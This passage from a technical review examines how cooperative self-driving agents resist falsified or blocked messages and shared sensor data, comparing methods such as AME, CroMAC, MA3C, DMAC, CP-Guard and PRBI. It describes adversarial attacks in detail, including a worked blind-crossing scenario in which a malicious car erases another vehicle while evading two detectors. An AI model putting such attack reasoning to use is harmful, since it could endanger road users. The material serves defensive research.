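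The attacker falsified up to three messages to one victim in the first two tasks. Some attacks used random or preset distortions, and others were trained to lower the victim's reward. The cars' version of AME used pairs of messages, which guarantees protection against two false messages in both tasks.

With one or two false messages, AME's reward stayed close to its level without false messages. With three, more than the guarantee covers, it fell further but stayed higher than the reward of undefended agents or agents trained under attack. Under the learned attacks, those other agents sometimes did worse than agents that never communicated. On the digit task, AME similarly kept its precision, while undefended agents lost much of theirs. Sun and colleagues report these results as graphs, averaged over five training runs.

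Because the attacks were learned, this is good evidence that voting works when messages overlap. But agents in the food and inventory tasks don't affect each other through their actions, whereas at a junction, whether one vehicle can drive safely depends on what another does at the same moment.

Sun and colleagues also suggest using AME to identify agents that send false messages. The receiver works out which action it would take based on each message alone, and suspects the senders whose messages lead to actions far from the median. In a test with two hacked agents and six honest ones, the hacked agents stood out. At the blind crossing, this check would flag B because of its warning, even though the warning is true.

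### CroMAC: every message changes a little

Yuan and colleagues reject AME's assumption as unrealistic because interference can reach every channel. Their method, CroMAC, instead assumes that each number in a message changes by at most ε.

CroMAC first converts each message, along with the car's own history, into an estimate of the situation and a variance that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. It combines them so that more certain estimates count for more:

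μ = Σ (μⱼ / σⱼ²) / Σ (1 / σⱼ²)

If one message gives an estimate of 0 with a variance of 1, and another gives 1 with a variance of 0.25, the combined estimate is 0.8. Yuan and colleagues call the result a joint message representation.

The next step is to calculate how much a small change in the input can change the network's output. Suppose a layer computes 2x − y, and x and y can each shift by up to 0.1. The layer's output can shift by at most 0.3. Interval bound propagation repeats this calculation layer by layer to get a lower and an upper bound for each Q-value.

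For example, suppose brake has a value of −0.15 and gas a value of −9, and no permitted change can move either value by more than 4. Brake then has a value of at least −4.15 and gas at most −5, so brake stays the better action whichever permitted change the attacker makes. If the values could move by 5, the ranges would overlap and the guarantee would no longer hold.

Training therefore penalises overlap:

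L = Σ max(0, Q(a) − Q(y)) · max(0, upper Q(y) − lower Q(a))

where a is the chosen action and y is each alternative. The first factor is the gap between the two values. On an almost empty road, where gas is worth −0.1 and brake −0.15, the gap is so small that overlap hardly matters. The penalty falls mainly on decisions where the wrong action would be costly, which are also the ones a good attacker picks.

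Yuan and colleagues say that this gives agents guaranteed lower bounds on their action values, but the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. During training, CroMAC calculates the bounds from a compressed description of the whole simulated situation, and trains the joint message representation to resemble that description. It shifts the description by κ · ε to allow for false messages. The number κ should reflect how much the combining step can magnify a change in the messages, but Yuan and colleagues choose both κ and a cap on the network's weights by experiment.

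The derivation doesn't show that the real changes in the messages stay within κ · ε either. It subtracts two weight terms that should be added, and the resulting limit also contains differences between the messages themselves, which don't shrink when ε does. The network's bounds hold for shifts of up to κ · ε in the description, and the experiments test whether the real changes in the messages stay within that amount.

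### CroMAC at the junction

Yuan and colleagues used two versions of the easy junction, in which cars see only their own cell. The "slow" version has up to five cars and a maximum arrival rate of 0.3, and the "fast" version has up to four cars and a maximum rate of 0.4. The main attack, FGSM, calculates the gradient once and moves every number in a message by ε in the harmful direction. PGD (projected gradient descent) takes three smaller steps.

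The table gives success rates on the slow version, with the spread over five training runs.

| Attack | CroMAC | AME |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% ± 7 | 12% ± 7 |
| Random changes | 46% ± 20 | 13% ± 3 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.0003 | 29% ± 12 | 13% ± 6 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.0004 | 31% ± 9 | 13% ± 6 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.0005 | 37% ± 14 | 12% ± 6 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.0006 | 42% ± 16 | 8% ± 2 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.0007 | 32% ± 18 | 13% ± 6 |
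| PGD | 31% ± 23 | 15% ± 6 |

CroMAC scored higher than AME in every row, and neither system got clearly worse under attack. But both did badly even when every message was true. In similar set-ups tested by Singh and colleagues and by Weil and colleagues, cars succeeded in about 30 per cent of episodes without messages and in over 90 per cent with them. CroMAC's 31 per cent with only true messages is about what those cars achieved without messages. Differences in training or episode length could account for some of the shortfall, but when true messages help a team so little, false ones have little benefit to take away. AME's 12 per cent suggests that its cars never learned the task.

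Yuan and colleagues report that their own no-message team did worst in every task, so messages presumably gave CroMAC some benefit. They also say that CroMAC with true messages performs about as well as a team with full, undisturbed communication, and that such a team can solve all the tasks. These last two claims are hard to reconcile with the 31 per cent figure.

The changes were also very small. The standard attack used an ε of 0.0005 on the slow version and 0.001 on the fast version. Rounding a number to three decimal places can shift it by 0.0005. If a message contains 32 numbers, shifting each by 0.0005 gives a change with a total length of about 0.003, whereas Standen and colleagues allowed a length of 1. The two teams' messages may use different scales, but the difference isn't large enough to make the attacks similar.

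Hallway, another of their tasks, is a better test. Three agents start at random places in separate corridors and must reach the goal at the same moment, each seeing only its own position. Both systems worked here when the messages were true, with CroMAC succeeding in 93 per cent of episodes and AME in 98 per cent. With ε at 0.5, CroMAC succeeded in 91 per cent and AME in 62 per cent. At 0.7, the rates were 66 and 10 per cent, although the results varied widely between training runs.

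This supports the claim that AME can fail when every message changes, but it doesn't contradict AME's theorem, which requires most messages to be true. Each Hallway agent also receives only two messages, so AME couldn't guarantee anything even if only one were false.

### A few big lies or many small errors

CroMAC has the opposite weakness, because its guarantee covers only small changes to a message. If a message uses 1 for a clear crossing and −1 for an occupied one, a false message shifts the number by 2, thousands of times more than CroMAC's junction tests allowed. Sun and colleagues make the same point about limits on size, noting that replacing one word in a sentence can change its meaning completely and makes a large numerical change. The table applies both sets of limits to faults that real vehicles might have.

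| Fault | Within AME's limits? | Within CroMAC's limits? |
|---|---|---|
| One malicious car among many | yes | only if its lies are tiny |
| One car with a broken sensor | yes | only if the errors are tiny |
| Rounding or slight noise in every message | no | yes, if no number shifts by more than ε |
| A positioning error that affects all nearby cars | no | only if it is small |
| One attacker posing as most of the cars | no | no, if the lies are large |
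| The same serious software fault in most cars | no | no |

AME counts messages and assumes that each comes from a different car, so an attacker with five false identities would outnumber four honest cars. The system that issues identities has to protect against this, because voting among the messages cannot reveal it.

A combined guarantee would have to cover both a few large lies and small errors in all the other messages. Neither AME nor CroMAC provides one, but AME's argument for continuous actions is a possible starting point. The median would still fall within the range of actions from the honest groups, but small errors would widen that range. Bounds like CroMAC's could limit the widening.

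Certificates also exist for other kinds of cooperating agents. In *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2023) certify teams of two and four agents. Smoothing usually means adding random noise to what an agent observes, repeating the decision many times and checking whether the most common action leads by enough that no small change to the observation would alter it. They tested their method on agents trained with QMIX and VDN, whose standard forms involve no messages. There seems to be no certificate from 2025 or 2026 with published tests on vehicles that exchange messages.

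## Does training with corrupted messages make the cars robust?

Researchers can also train cars with false messages before the test, so that the cars learn to drive safely despite them. This method, called adversarial training, changes the cars themselves instead of adding a filter, and it does not guarantee protection against attacks that were not included in the training.

### Cars that never practised

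Lee and colleagues tested up to ten cars at a time, each of which observed only its own route. With intact messages, the cars succeeded almost every time. Corrupting the messages with random vectors cut performance by about 60 per cent. Lee and colleagues describe no corrupted messages in training, so the cars apparently first encountered them in the test and had never been rewarded for discounting a message.

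The experiment doesn't show whether training with random vectors would have helped, because it didn't include a second team trained that way. It also didn't test cars trained without messages. In earlier papers, such cars scored anywhere from 3 to 79 per cent on medium maps, so the score of about 40 per cent under attack could be better or worse than driving without messages.

### Training cars and attacker in turn

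Adversarial training usually goes like this:

1. Train the cars with true messages until they can drive.
2. Freeze the cars and train an attacker to lower their reward.
3. Freeze the attacker and train the cars while it falsifies their messages.
4. Return to step 2 and repeat.

In the notation of the model above, the aim is a policy π that solves

max over π of min over v of E[Σ γᵗ · r(t)]

where v is the adversary. The cars want the highest reward they can get against whichever attacker is worst for them. Training only approximates this, since neither side ever finds its best answer exactly.

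Cars trained with corrupted messages can learn to recognise lies that follow a pattern, and they can learn to be more careful. At the blind crossing there may be no pattern to find, so they can only learn caution, and the right amount depends on how common lies are. Suppose half the cars always send "clear" in training. The risk after a "clear" message is then one in three, and car A learns to brake whatever message it receives. If only one in a thousand cars on the road lies, the risk is 0.1 per cent, far below the 1.5 per cent that justifies braking for a step, and A keeps stopping unnecessarily. The success rate would not show these unnecessary stops, because it ignores delay.

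With enough attacks in training, the cars may end up ignoring messages altogether, as Lee and colleagues' message-free agents do by design. In a driving simulator with eight cars at an unsignalled crossing, these agents succeeded in 97.1 per cent of cases, compared with 98.3 per cent for a version that kept its messages. But a standard method without messages reached 97.7 per cent. The crossing was a poor test of what cars lose without messages, because they could detect each other with simulated lidar.

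### Why practice against one attacker can fail against another

If an attacker reverses every message, turning "clear" into "occupied" and vice versa, cars that train only against this attacker can learn to read the messages backwards. They will then drive safely under attack but crash when the messages are accurate. A real network would rarely go that far, but it can overfit to one attacker's behavior in subtler ways.

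Yuan and colleagues designed MA3C to prevent this by training a team against 20 different attackers. Each attacker consists of a small network for each sender. Ten cars exchange 90 messages per step, so with 32 numbers per message, a single network would have to output 2,880 numbers at once. Each MA3C network takes one sender's observations as input and alters only that car's nine outgoing messages, or 288 numbers. The networks share one reward, the negative of the team's reward. In two tasks unrelated to driving, attackers built this way did more damage than a single large network.

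Twenty near-identical attackers would be little better than one, so MA3C also measures how much they differ. It compares the effects they have on the team. For each attacker, it records ten episodes of the team under attack, and a network condenses them into a short list of numbers. That network learns by using the list to predict what happens next in each episode, which forces the list to describe how the team behaves under this attacker. The population then changes in rounds:

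1. Pick a quarter of the attackers at random and train them further against the current team.
2. For each newly trained attacker, find the most similar one in the population.
3. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, add the new attacker and remove the oldest one in the population. Otherwise keep whichever of the two does more harm.

After ten rounds, the team trains again, against a randomly chosen attacker in each episode. For the traffic junction, Yuan and colleagues repeated this whole cycle 20 times.

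The team learns to maximise its average reward over the population of attackers, which is a weaker goal than doing well against the worst one. A team that succeeds in 95 per cent of episodes against each of 19 attackers, but in only 20 per cent against the twentieth, still averages 91 per cent.

### What variety adds

MA3C's junction result appears only as a graph, so the clearest numbers come from two other tasks. One is Hallway, the corridor task also used to test CroMAC. The other is Gold Panner, in which one of three agents starts within sight of some gold and must tell the other two where it is, because all three have to pick it up at the same time. The table gives average success rates over five training runs. The "new attackers" are ones the teams had not met in training.

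| What the team practised against | Hallway, true messages | Hallway, random noise | Hallway, new attackers | Gold Panner, true messages | Gold Panner, new attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 53% | 0% | 88% | 38% |
| Random noise | 99% | 100% | 13% | 88% | 41% |
| One learned attacker and its earlier versions | 67% | 67% | 88% | 86% | 81% |
| A population with no rule for variety | 66% | 68% | 96% | 86% | 68% |
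| MA3C | 97% | 79% | 98% | 87% | 81% |

The Hallway team that trained with noise handled noise perfectly but failed in 87 per cent of episodes against learned attackers. MA3C's team trained with deliberately false messages, which did not fully prepare it for noise. Its gap was smaller and in the opposite direction, with success in 98 per cent of episodes against learned attackers and 79 per cent under noise.

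Training with corrupted messages also hurt performance when the messages were true. The Hallway team that trained against one attacker succeeded in 67 per cent of these episodes, with a spread of 47 points between training runs, so some runs must have gone very badly. MA3C largely avoided this problem.

MA3C's advantage over training against a single attacker varied a lot between tasks. In Gold Panner the two methods tied, at 81 per cent on the original map and 76 per cent on a larger one. In one StarCraft II battle against new attackers, MA3C's team won 67 per cent of the time, while the team trained against a single attacker won 28 per cent.

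Even with true messages, AME, the voting method, succeeded in only 23 per cent of Gold Panner episodes on the smaller map and none on the larger one. Yuan and colleagues suspect that leaving out some of the messages loses the only one that gives the gold's location. Voting can lose the only warning at the blind crossing in the same way.

On the medium junction map, TarMAC cars trained with MA3C reportedly did better than those trained with the other methods. The attacker could change the numbers in each message by a total of 16, which is 0.5 each if spread evenly over 32 numbers. That is a thousand times the usual change in CroMAC's tests on the slow junction, although the two systems' messages may use different scales.

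The new attackers were also less different from the training attackers than "new" suggests, because Yuan and colleagues produced them with MA3C's own method. They took four from each of five stages of the attackers' training and averaged the team's results over all 20. This average gives the first-stage attackers, which had learned little, as much weight as the strongest ones, which someone who wanted to cause a crash would use.

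In StarCraft, the researchers also let attackers make changes up to eight times as large as those in training. Every team got worse as the changes grew, but MA3C's team stayed ahead of the others.

Training against attackers takes longer. On the smaller Gold Panner map, ordinary training took 9 hours, training against one attacker took about 30 hours, and MA3C took just over five days.

### DMAC blocks the busiest channels

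Ma, Wang and colleagues train the cars with missing messages instead of false ones, using DMAC, the method they introduce in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*. They argue that learned communication tends to concentrate on a few pairs of agents, and that a team that relies on a few channels fails when an attacker reaches those channels.

DMAC works with systems that learn which agents should communicate with each other. In I2C, a car requests information from another only if it predicts that the answer will affect its choice. In T2MAC, agents assess how strong and relevant each link is before using it.

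The first step is to train an adversary that blocks channels. It has one small network for each pair of cars, so 45 networks for ten cars, and each decides at every step whether to cut the link between its two cars in both directions. The network's input describes both cars and their surroundings, with nearby cars counting more than distant ones. The adversary as a whole tries to maximise

r̂ = 1 / ( Σ γᵗ · [w₁ · R(t) + w₂ · M(t)] + ξ )

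where R(t) is the team's reward at step t, M(t) is the number of blocked channels, w₁ and w₂ are weights, and ξ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The adversary earns more when the team earns less, and also when it blocks fewer channels. Without the second part, it could simply block everything and would never learn which channels matter.

The formula works as intended when the sum is positive. For example, with both weights set to 1 and γ and ξ ignored, the result is 1/22, or 0.045, if the team earns 20 in total while the adversary blocks two channels. If the team earns only 10, the result rises to 1/12, or 0.083. If the adversary blocks eight channels to bring the team's earnings down to 10, the result is lower, at 1/18, or 0.056.

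At the traffic junction, however, the rewards are negative. If the team's total is −8 and the adversary blocks two channels, the sum is −6 and the result is −0.17. If it blocks nine without hurting the team, the sum is +1 and the result rises to 1. An adversary trained on this formula would be rewarded for blocking channels that don't matter. Shifting the junction's rewards so that they are always positive would solve this, but the paper's main text doesn't mention it.

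In the second step, the adversary blocks the team's channels while the team retrains. An agent that can no longer reach its usual partner has to get information elsewhere, so communication should spread more evenly.

### Was communication concentrated?

Ma and colleagues report that 30 per cent of T2MAC's channels carried nearly 70 per cent of its communication. They also counted how often agents used each channel in a StarCraft battle and a hunting game.

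| Task and system | Busiest channel | Quietest channel | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, T2MAC | 47.3 | 8.2 | 28.6 | 14.0 |
| StarCraft, T2MAC with DMAC | 42.5 | 15.2 | 28.4 | 9.0 |
| StarCraft, I2C | 51.2 | 8.0 | 30.0 | 13.6 |
| StarCraft, I2C with DMAC | 41.2 | 15.0 | 28.2 | 8.8 |
| Hunting, T2MAC | 44.2 | 8.5 | 23.9 | 12.6 |
| Hunting, T2MAC with DMAC | 36.5 | 15.5 | 26.1 | 7.2 |
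| Hunting, I2C | 44.3 | 8.1 | 24.0 | 12.4 |
| Hunting, I2C with DMAC | 36.4 | 15.1 | 26.2 | 7.3 |

In StarCraft, the busiest T2MAC channel carried almost six times as much communication as the quietest before retraining, and less than three times as much afterwards. Total communication hardly changed in StarCraft but rose by 9 per cent in the hunting game.

The 70 per cent figure doesn't fit these counts. Even if 30 per cent of the channels were as busy as the busiest one, they would carry only 50 per cent of T2MAC's communication in StarCraft and 55 per cent in the hunting game. Perhaps the 70 per cent figure comes from a different count. The table still shows that communication is clearly concentrated, but less than the 70 per cent figure suggests.

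Neither task is the traffic junction, where concentration may mean something different. Cars there come and go on random routes, and the channel that matters at any moment is the one between two cars, A and B, that are about to meet. If only B can supply its position, cutting the link between them leaves A with no other source for it.

### The junction results

Ma and colleagues tested DMAC on a junction with ten cars. They compared it with AME and with R-MACRL, the filter that repairs messages, and ran both of those methods themselves. They tested each method against a learned attack and, separately, against random messages within the normal range.

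| System | True messages | Learned attack | Random messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2MAC | 91.7% | 45.8% | 43.6% |
| T2MAC with R-MACRL | 90.8% | 47.4% | 49.1% |
| T2MAC with AME | 91.9% | 50.8% | 53.5% |
| T2MAC with DMAC | 93.8% | 70.4% | 73.8% |
| I2C | 85.2% | 37.7% | 38.2% |
| I2C with R-MACRL | 86.2% | 40.2% | 42.7% |
| I2C with AME | 87.3% | 43.6% | 50.7% |
| I2C with DMAC | 90.4% | 67.3% | 70.1% |

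DMAC had the best score in every column. Under the learned attack, it recovered 54 per cent of T2MAC's loss and 62 per cent of I2C's. AME recovered 11 and 12 per cent, and R-MACRL 3 and 5 per cent. Even so, T2MAC cars with DMAC failed in about 30 per cent of attacked episodes, nearly five times as often as with true messages.

The summary in the paper's introduction slightly overstates DMAC's improvement over the rival methods under the learned attack. For T2MAC, it gives relative gains of 47.9 to 81.9 per cent across four tasks. But at the junction, DMAC reaches 70.4 per cent and AME 50.8 per cent, a difference of 19.6 percentage points and a relative gain of about 39 per cent, so the range should start there. The other three ranges that Ma and colleagues give, for I2C and for random messages, match their table.

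Several things may explain the rival methods' low scores. In Xue and colleagues' own junction tests, a filter recovered nearly three-quarters of the average loss, but it had trained against the same attack it faced in testing, and only one car was malicious. AME needs most messages to be true, and the main text of the DMAC paper doesn't state how many messages the attacker could falsify at once. T2MAC and I2C also send messages selectively, which may leave AME with too few to vote on. Someone who knows AME or R-MACRL better might have got higher scores from them. The table also gives no spread over training runs for any method.

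Some of DMAC's gain may also come from the extra training, since its cars improved even when every message was true, by 2 points with T2MAC and 5 with I2C. The main comparison doesn't include a team that trained for just as long with all its channels open, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the blocking. It also doesn't include cars trained without messages, so it's unclear whether 70 per cent under attack is better than driving without messages.

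### Blocked in training, false in the test

DMAC's cars trained with some messages missing, which a car can notice, but in the test every message arrived and some were false. Given this difference, it is surprising that the training helped so much against false messages.

A likely reason is that much of the harm from both random messages and the learned attack came from the loss of true information, which blocked channels had prepared the cars for. The random-message column shows that random messages harmed T2MAC slightly more than the learned attack did, and I2C almost as much. A well-trained attacker with the same access could have sent random messages too, so this one either had not learned much or could change fewer messages. Lee and colleagues' cars lost a similar amount when they received random vectors. An attacker that sends "clear" at the most dangerous moment would be a harder test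 for DMAC.

It also matters whether the attacker was retrained after DMAC changed the cars. Ma and colleagues call their attack adaptive, but they write that the retrained StarCraft team faced "the same attack" as the original one, which could mean the same trained attacker or only the same training method. If it was the same attacker, DMAC's cars faced false messages designed for a different team.

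*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) describes a stricter procedure, though its attackers take over a team member's actions instead of its messages. During training, the researchers kept versions of the team that had become more robust without losing reward in normal cooperation. They then froze every parameter of the robust agents and trained a new adversary against them. While learning, the adversary could use the simulation's full state and the reward, but in the test it had only its own observations.

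The same procedure would work at the junction. An experimenter would freeze each of the eight teams in the DMAC table, train a separate message attacker against each one for the same length of time, and report each team's worst result alongside the average.

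## What do false shared sensor data do to a self-driving car?

Self-driving cars carry cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. They can share the data from these sensors with each other, which is called collaborative perception. A car waiting at a junction can then help another car detect a cyclist behind a building, even though the cyclist has no radio.

### What the cars share

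*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways for cars to share sensor data. Cars can exchange raw lidar points (early fusion), which takes a lot of bandwidth, or only the boxes that mark detected objects (late fusion), which takes very little. Most research uses a compromise called intermediate fusion, in which cars exchange half-processed data from inside their neural networks.

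Each car's network turns its lidar scan into a feature map, a grid of the surroundings seen from above, with a list of numbers for each cell. The receiver lines up the incoming maps with its own and combines them. The rest of its network then outputs a box for each road user, along with a confidence score. In symbols,

mᵢ = F(xᵢ)

Z = G(m₁, m₂, …, m_N)

where xᵢ is car i's scan, F is the first part of the network, G is the rest and Z is the set of boxes.

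A position message describes only the car that sends it, but a feature map covers everything within range of the sender's sensors, so a malicious car can send false data about dozens of other road users at once. The map doesn't include anyone's intentions, so the receiver has to track each detected object over several frames to predict where it is going.

### Small changes that hide cars

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* that small changes to a feature map can make the receiver miss real cars and detect false ones. Their white-box attacker changes each number in the map by at most 0.1. It uses the gradient to lower the scores of cars the receiver's network would detect, and to raise the scores for objects where the network would find only background. Random changes of the same size had no effect.

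The tests used recordings from real lidar-equipped vehicles. A simulator recreated what other cars in each scene would have recorded, which gave groups of up to seven cars. The measure is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a network finds most of the real objects with few false detections. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, is more than 0.7. If the box for a 4-metre car is 1 metre too far forward, the ratio is 3/5, or 0.6, and the box counts as wrong.

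The table gives AP with true data and with one malicious car. The number of cars includes the receiver and the malicious car.

| How the receiver combines maps | 2 cars | 4 cars | 6 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.1 → 0.9 | 89.3 → 12.9 | 92.4 → 41.8 |
| V2VNet, a learned method that averages | 82.2 → 7.6 | 89.9 → 52.3 | 92.9 → 76.2 |
| V2VNet with the median | 82.1 → 12.8 | 87.1 → 67.7 | 90.8 → 86.3 |

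A single attacker has less effect when there are more honest senders, as in CommNet, because each map contributes less to the result. Taking the median of the maps protects better than averaging them, but it scores about 2 points lower with six cars when all the data are true.

Malicious cars do more damage when they work together. When two of four cars were malicious, AP fell to 39.0 if each calculated its changes separately and to 28.3 if they calculated them jointly. With three malicious cars, AP fell to 24.3 with separate calculation and 12.1 with joint calculation.

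Adversarial training worked well against these attacks. In groups of four, a network trained against one malicious car scored 90.0 under that attack, compared with 52.3 for the original network, and did no worse than the original when the data were true. Against three coordinated attackers, it scored 75.3, while a network trained against three scored 88.5. However, the attacker took only one gradient step per frame and stayed within the limit of 0.1 used in training, so a stronger attack might do more damage.

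The attacker also needs to know the network. When Tu and colleagues calculated the changes on a different network trained for the same task, AP with two cars fell only from 82.2 to 81.3. It fell to 72.5 when the attacker first used intercepted messages to train its own network to produce similar features.

Zhang and colleagues consider this attack unrealistic because the attacker would need every car's data for a frame before they could have arrived, and can't choose which object to hide. In their own attack, the attacker uses the previous frame to prepare changes that add or erase an object at a chosen place. This attack succeeded in more than 86 per cent of simulated cases and ran in real time on real vehicles.

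### CP-Guard compares senders with the receiver's own view

Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *CP-Guard*, look for senders whose data conflict with what the receiver's own sensors show. Their network labels each cell of a map as vehicle, road, building and so on. The defence works as follows:

1. The receiver makes a map from its own lidar alone.
2. It splits the senders into two groups and makes a fused map for each group by combining the group's features with its own.
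3. It compares each fused map with its own map. If they agree well enough, it accepts the whole group.
4. If not, it splits the group again, until it has isolated the malicious senders or found enough honest ones.

The agreement score is

S = Σⱼ wⱼ Σᵢ pᵢⱼ · qᵢⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ (Σᵢ pᵢⱼ + Σᵢ qᵢⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that cell i belongs to class j in the receiver's own map, qᵢⱼ is the same for the fused map, and wⱼ gives more weight to rare classes. Hu and colleagues write that similar maps score close to 1, but by this formula two identical maps score at most 0.5. They accept a group if it scores above 0.08, although one line of their printed algorithm has this test the wrong way round.

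The receiver let malicious data through when the threshold was 0.02, and at 0.15 it rejected so much legitimate data that it did little better than a car using only its own sensors.

### Comparing with the previous frame

CP-Guard fails if the receiver's own view is wrong, for instance because someone is firing a laser at its lidar. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, therefore trust no car in advance, including the receiver. Their method, PRBI, compares the detected objects with those in the last frame that passed the test:

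J = matching boxes / (boxes now + boxes before − matching boxes)

If each frame has 10 boxes and 9 match, J is 9/11, or 0.82. J was typically around 0.8 without an attack and rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack, so the alarm threshold is 0.35.

After an alarm, PRBI splits the cars into two groups, with the most suspicious cars together, and tests each group's fused result against the earlier frame. Every car in a group that passes gets credit. PRBI also estimates the number of malicious cars, k, from the share of tests that pass. In a random split, each malicious car has a one-in-two chance of being outside a given group, so the group contains none of them with a probability of about 1/2ᵏ. If a quarter of the tests pass, k is probably 2. PRBI repeats this over several frames and then excludes the k cars with the least credit.

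The method still has to trust something, and Yu and colleagues assume that the first frame is correct.

### How much the defences recover

Both teams used V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset. Hu and colleagues measured mIoU, which is how well the labelled map matched the true one, averaged over classes. They don't state how many senders were malicious in their main test. Yu and colleagues measured average precision (AP), with two of five cars malicious. In the table, BIM is a repeated version of FGSM, and C&W is an attack that optimises its changes more finely.

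| Defence and attack | True data | Own sensors only | Attack, no defence | Attack with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-Guard, FGSM | 40.5 | 37.1 | 21.6 | 39.3 |
| CP-Guard, PGD | 40.5 | 37.1 | 14.3 | 39.3 |
| CP-Guard, C&W | 40.5 | 37.1 | 29.8 | 38.0 |
| PRBI, PGD | 78.4 | 52.9 | 14.5 | 63.8 |
| PRBI, BIM | 78.4 | 52.9 | 11.7 | 64.9 |
| PRBI, C&W | 78.4 | 52.9 | 6.0 | 68.5 |

Without a defence, the receiver would have done much better by ignoring every message. With CP-Guard, it kept about two-thirds of the benefit of sharing under the FGSM and PGD attacks, but only a quarter under C&W. With PRBI, it kept between 43 and 61 per cent. Some loss is unavoidable, since excluding a malicious car also removes any true data it would have sent.

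According to the abstract of *All Vehicles Can Lie*, PRBI restores precision to between 79.4 and 86.9 per cent of its pre-attack level, but these figures are the share of the lost precision that PRBI recovered. The scores in the paper's table are between 81 and 87 per cent of the pre-attack level.

PRBI identified every malicious car, and in the test with two attackers it wrongly excluded 6 per cent of honest cars. With five cars, it usually needed two to four frames to identify the attackers. With 15 cars it took about 100 frames, and with 20 it took up to 500. At ten frames per second, 500 frames take 50 seconds, far longer than a car spends approaching a junction, though PRBI can leave out suspicious cars in the meantime.

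Each test of a group requires running part of the network again. PRBI needed an average of 2.5 tests per frame and CP-Guard needed 6.7. CP-Guard's counts fit a group of five senders, which would take only five tests to check one at a time. Splitting senders into groups therefore saves work only when there are many senders or few attackers. Neither paper reports how many milliseconds the tests take. A lidar that scans ten times per second leaves 100 milliseconds for all the processing of each scan, including these tests.

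The attackers in both papers tried to cause as many errors as possible and did not try to pass the agreement test, so the scores provide little evidence of how well the test works against attackers who adapt to it. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) lists several newer defences, including one that learns how closely each pair of cars should agree and adjusts trust levels as attacks change.

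### Why a detection score is not a crash rate

Nearly all of these tests use frames that researchers recorded or simulated beforehand. The receiver's path is already fixed, so whether its network detects or misses a car cannot change the next frame or lead to braking or a crash. AP also gives a parked car far behind the receiver the same weight as a car about to cross its path.

A large detection error can be harmless. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) points out that attackers who place false objects in the receiver's blind spots are hard to detect, but these objects tend to be too far away to matter. In a typical example, the nearest false object was more than 20 metres away.

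A small error can also be dangerous. If an attacker shifts a 2-metre-wide car half a metre sideways, the overlap is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6, which still counts as correct in tests that require only 0.5. Zhang and colleagues repeated such shifts frame after frame. The receiver's tracking software built up an error of about 1.4 metres, which its prediction software increased to 3 to 5 metres, so a car in the next lane seemed to be pulling in. In 25 to 46 per cent of simulated scenes, the strongest version of the attack brought the predicted gap below 3 metres, close enough to trigger emergency braking. Closed-loop tests confirmed that the car brakes.

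### Erasing a car at the blind crossing

Suppose cars A and B are each 30 metres from a crossing, approaching on different roads at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). A building hides them from each other until they are 10 metres from the crossing. Car C is waiting on the far side and can see B. C is malicious and sends A the features of an empty road.

If A takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it travels 5 metres before braking and 8.3 metres while braking. It has to react at least 13.3 metres from the crossing, so by the time it sees B for itself, it's too late to stop. For a collision, all of the following would still have to happen:

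1. B stays missing until A is within 13.3 metres, which takes about 17 frames at ten frames per second. If B appears in the shared view when A is 20 metres away, A can still stop.
2. No honest car gives A usable data about B. If car D can also see B, C can't just send an empty road and has to craft features that cancel D's.
3. A's defence accepts C's data.
4. A keeps its speed because it takes the road to be clear. Without any shared data A wouldn't detect B either, so C's false data only make matters worse if A would otherwise have slowed down for the blind corner.
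5. B doesn't stop or swerve, and the two cars arrive almost together. At this speed, a car 4 metres long needs 0.6 seconds to clear a strip 2 metres wide, so they miss each other if they arrive further apart than that.

The attack would barely change AP. In a recording of 100 frames with 20 vehicles in each, erasing B from 17 frames removes 17 of 2,000 correct detections, which lowers AP by less than one point.

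CP-Guard could even score a false map higher than an honest one. Suppose vehicles fill 10 cells in A's own map and B would fill another 10. Counting only the vehicle class, an honest fused map scores 10/(10 + 20), or 0.33, while a fused map without B scores 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. The false map agrees better with A's own map because A can't see B either.

PRBI would probably miss the attack too. If B disappears from a scene with 20 vehicles, J is 19/20, or 0.95, far above the alarm threshold. Yu and colleagues argue that an attack that leaves J high does little harm to perception. This is reasonable for the scene as a whole, but B is the car that matters here.

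The check from the 2023 study of data fabrication works better in this case, because cars also share maps of free and occupied areas. D's map would mark B's position as occupied, and C's would mark it as free or unknown, so A could find the conflict between D's map and its own list of objects. The check detected 91.5 per cent of attacks with less than 3 per cent false alarms, but it needs at least one honest car with a view of B.

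A then has to decide whether C or D is wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) exploited this problem without sending any false data in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*. They designed physical objects that lidar detects from some directions but not from others, so that one honest car disagreed with the rest. Defences based on agreement between cars flagged or suppressed the honest car in up to 88 per cent of scenes. If that happened to D, A would lose its only true report of B.

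## Do false messages cause crashes in realistic driving simulators?

In a closed-loop test, the car decides what to do at each step from its sensors and messages. Unlike in a test on recorded journeys, its braking or acceleration changes what happens next. Zhang and colleagues tested their half-metre shifts in shared sensor data this way, and the victim car braked needlessly on 9 of 12 simulated roads. Other researchers have falsified the messages that cars send about themselves and the traffic, and some of these led to collisions.

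### What cars send, and what a signature proves

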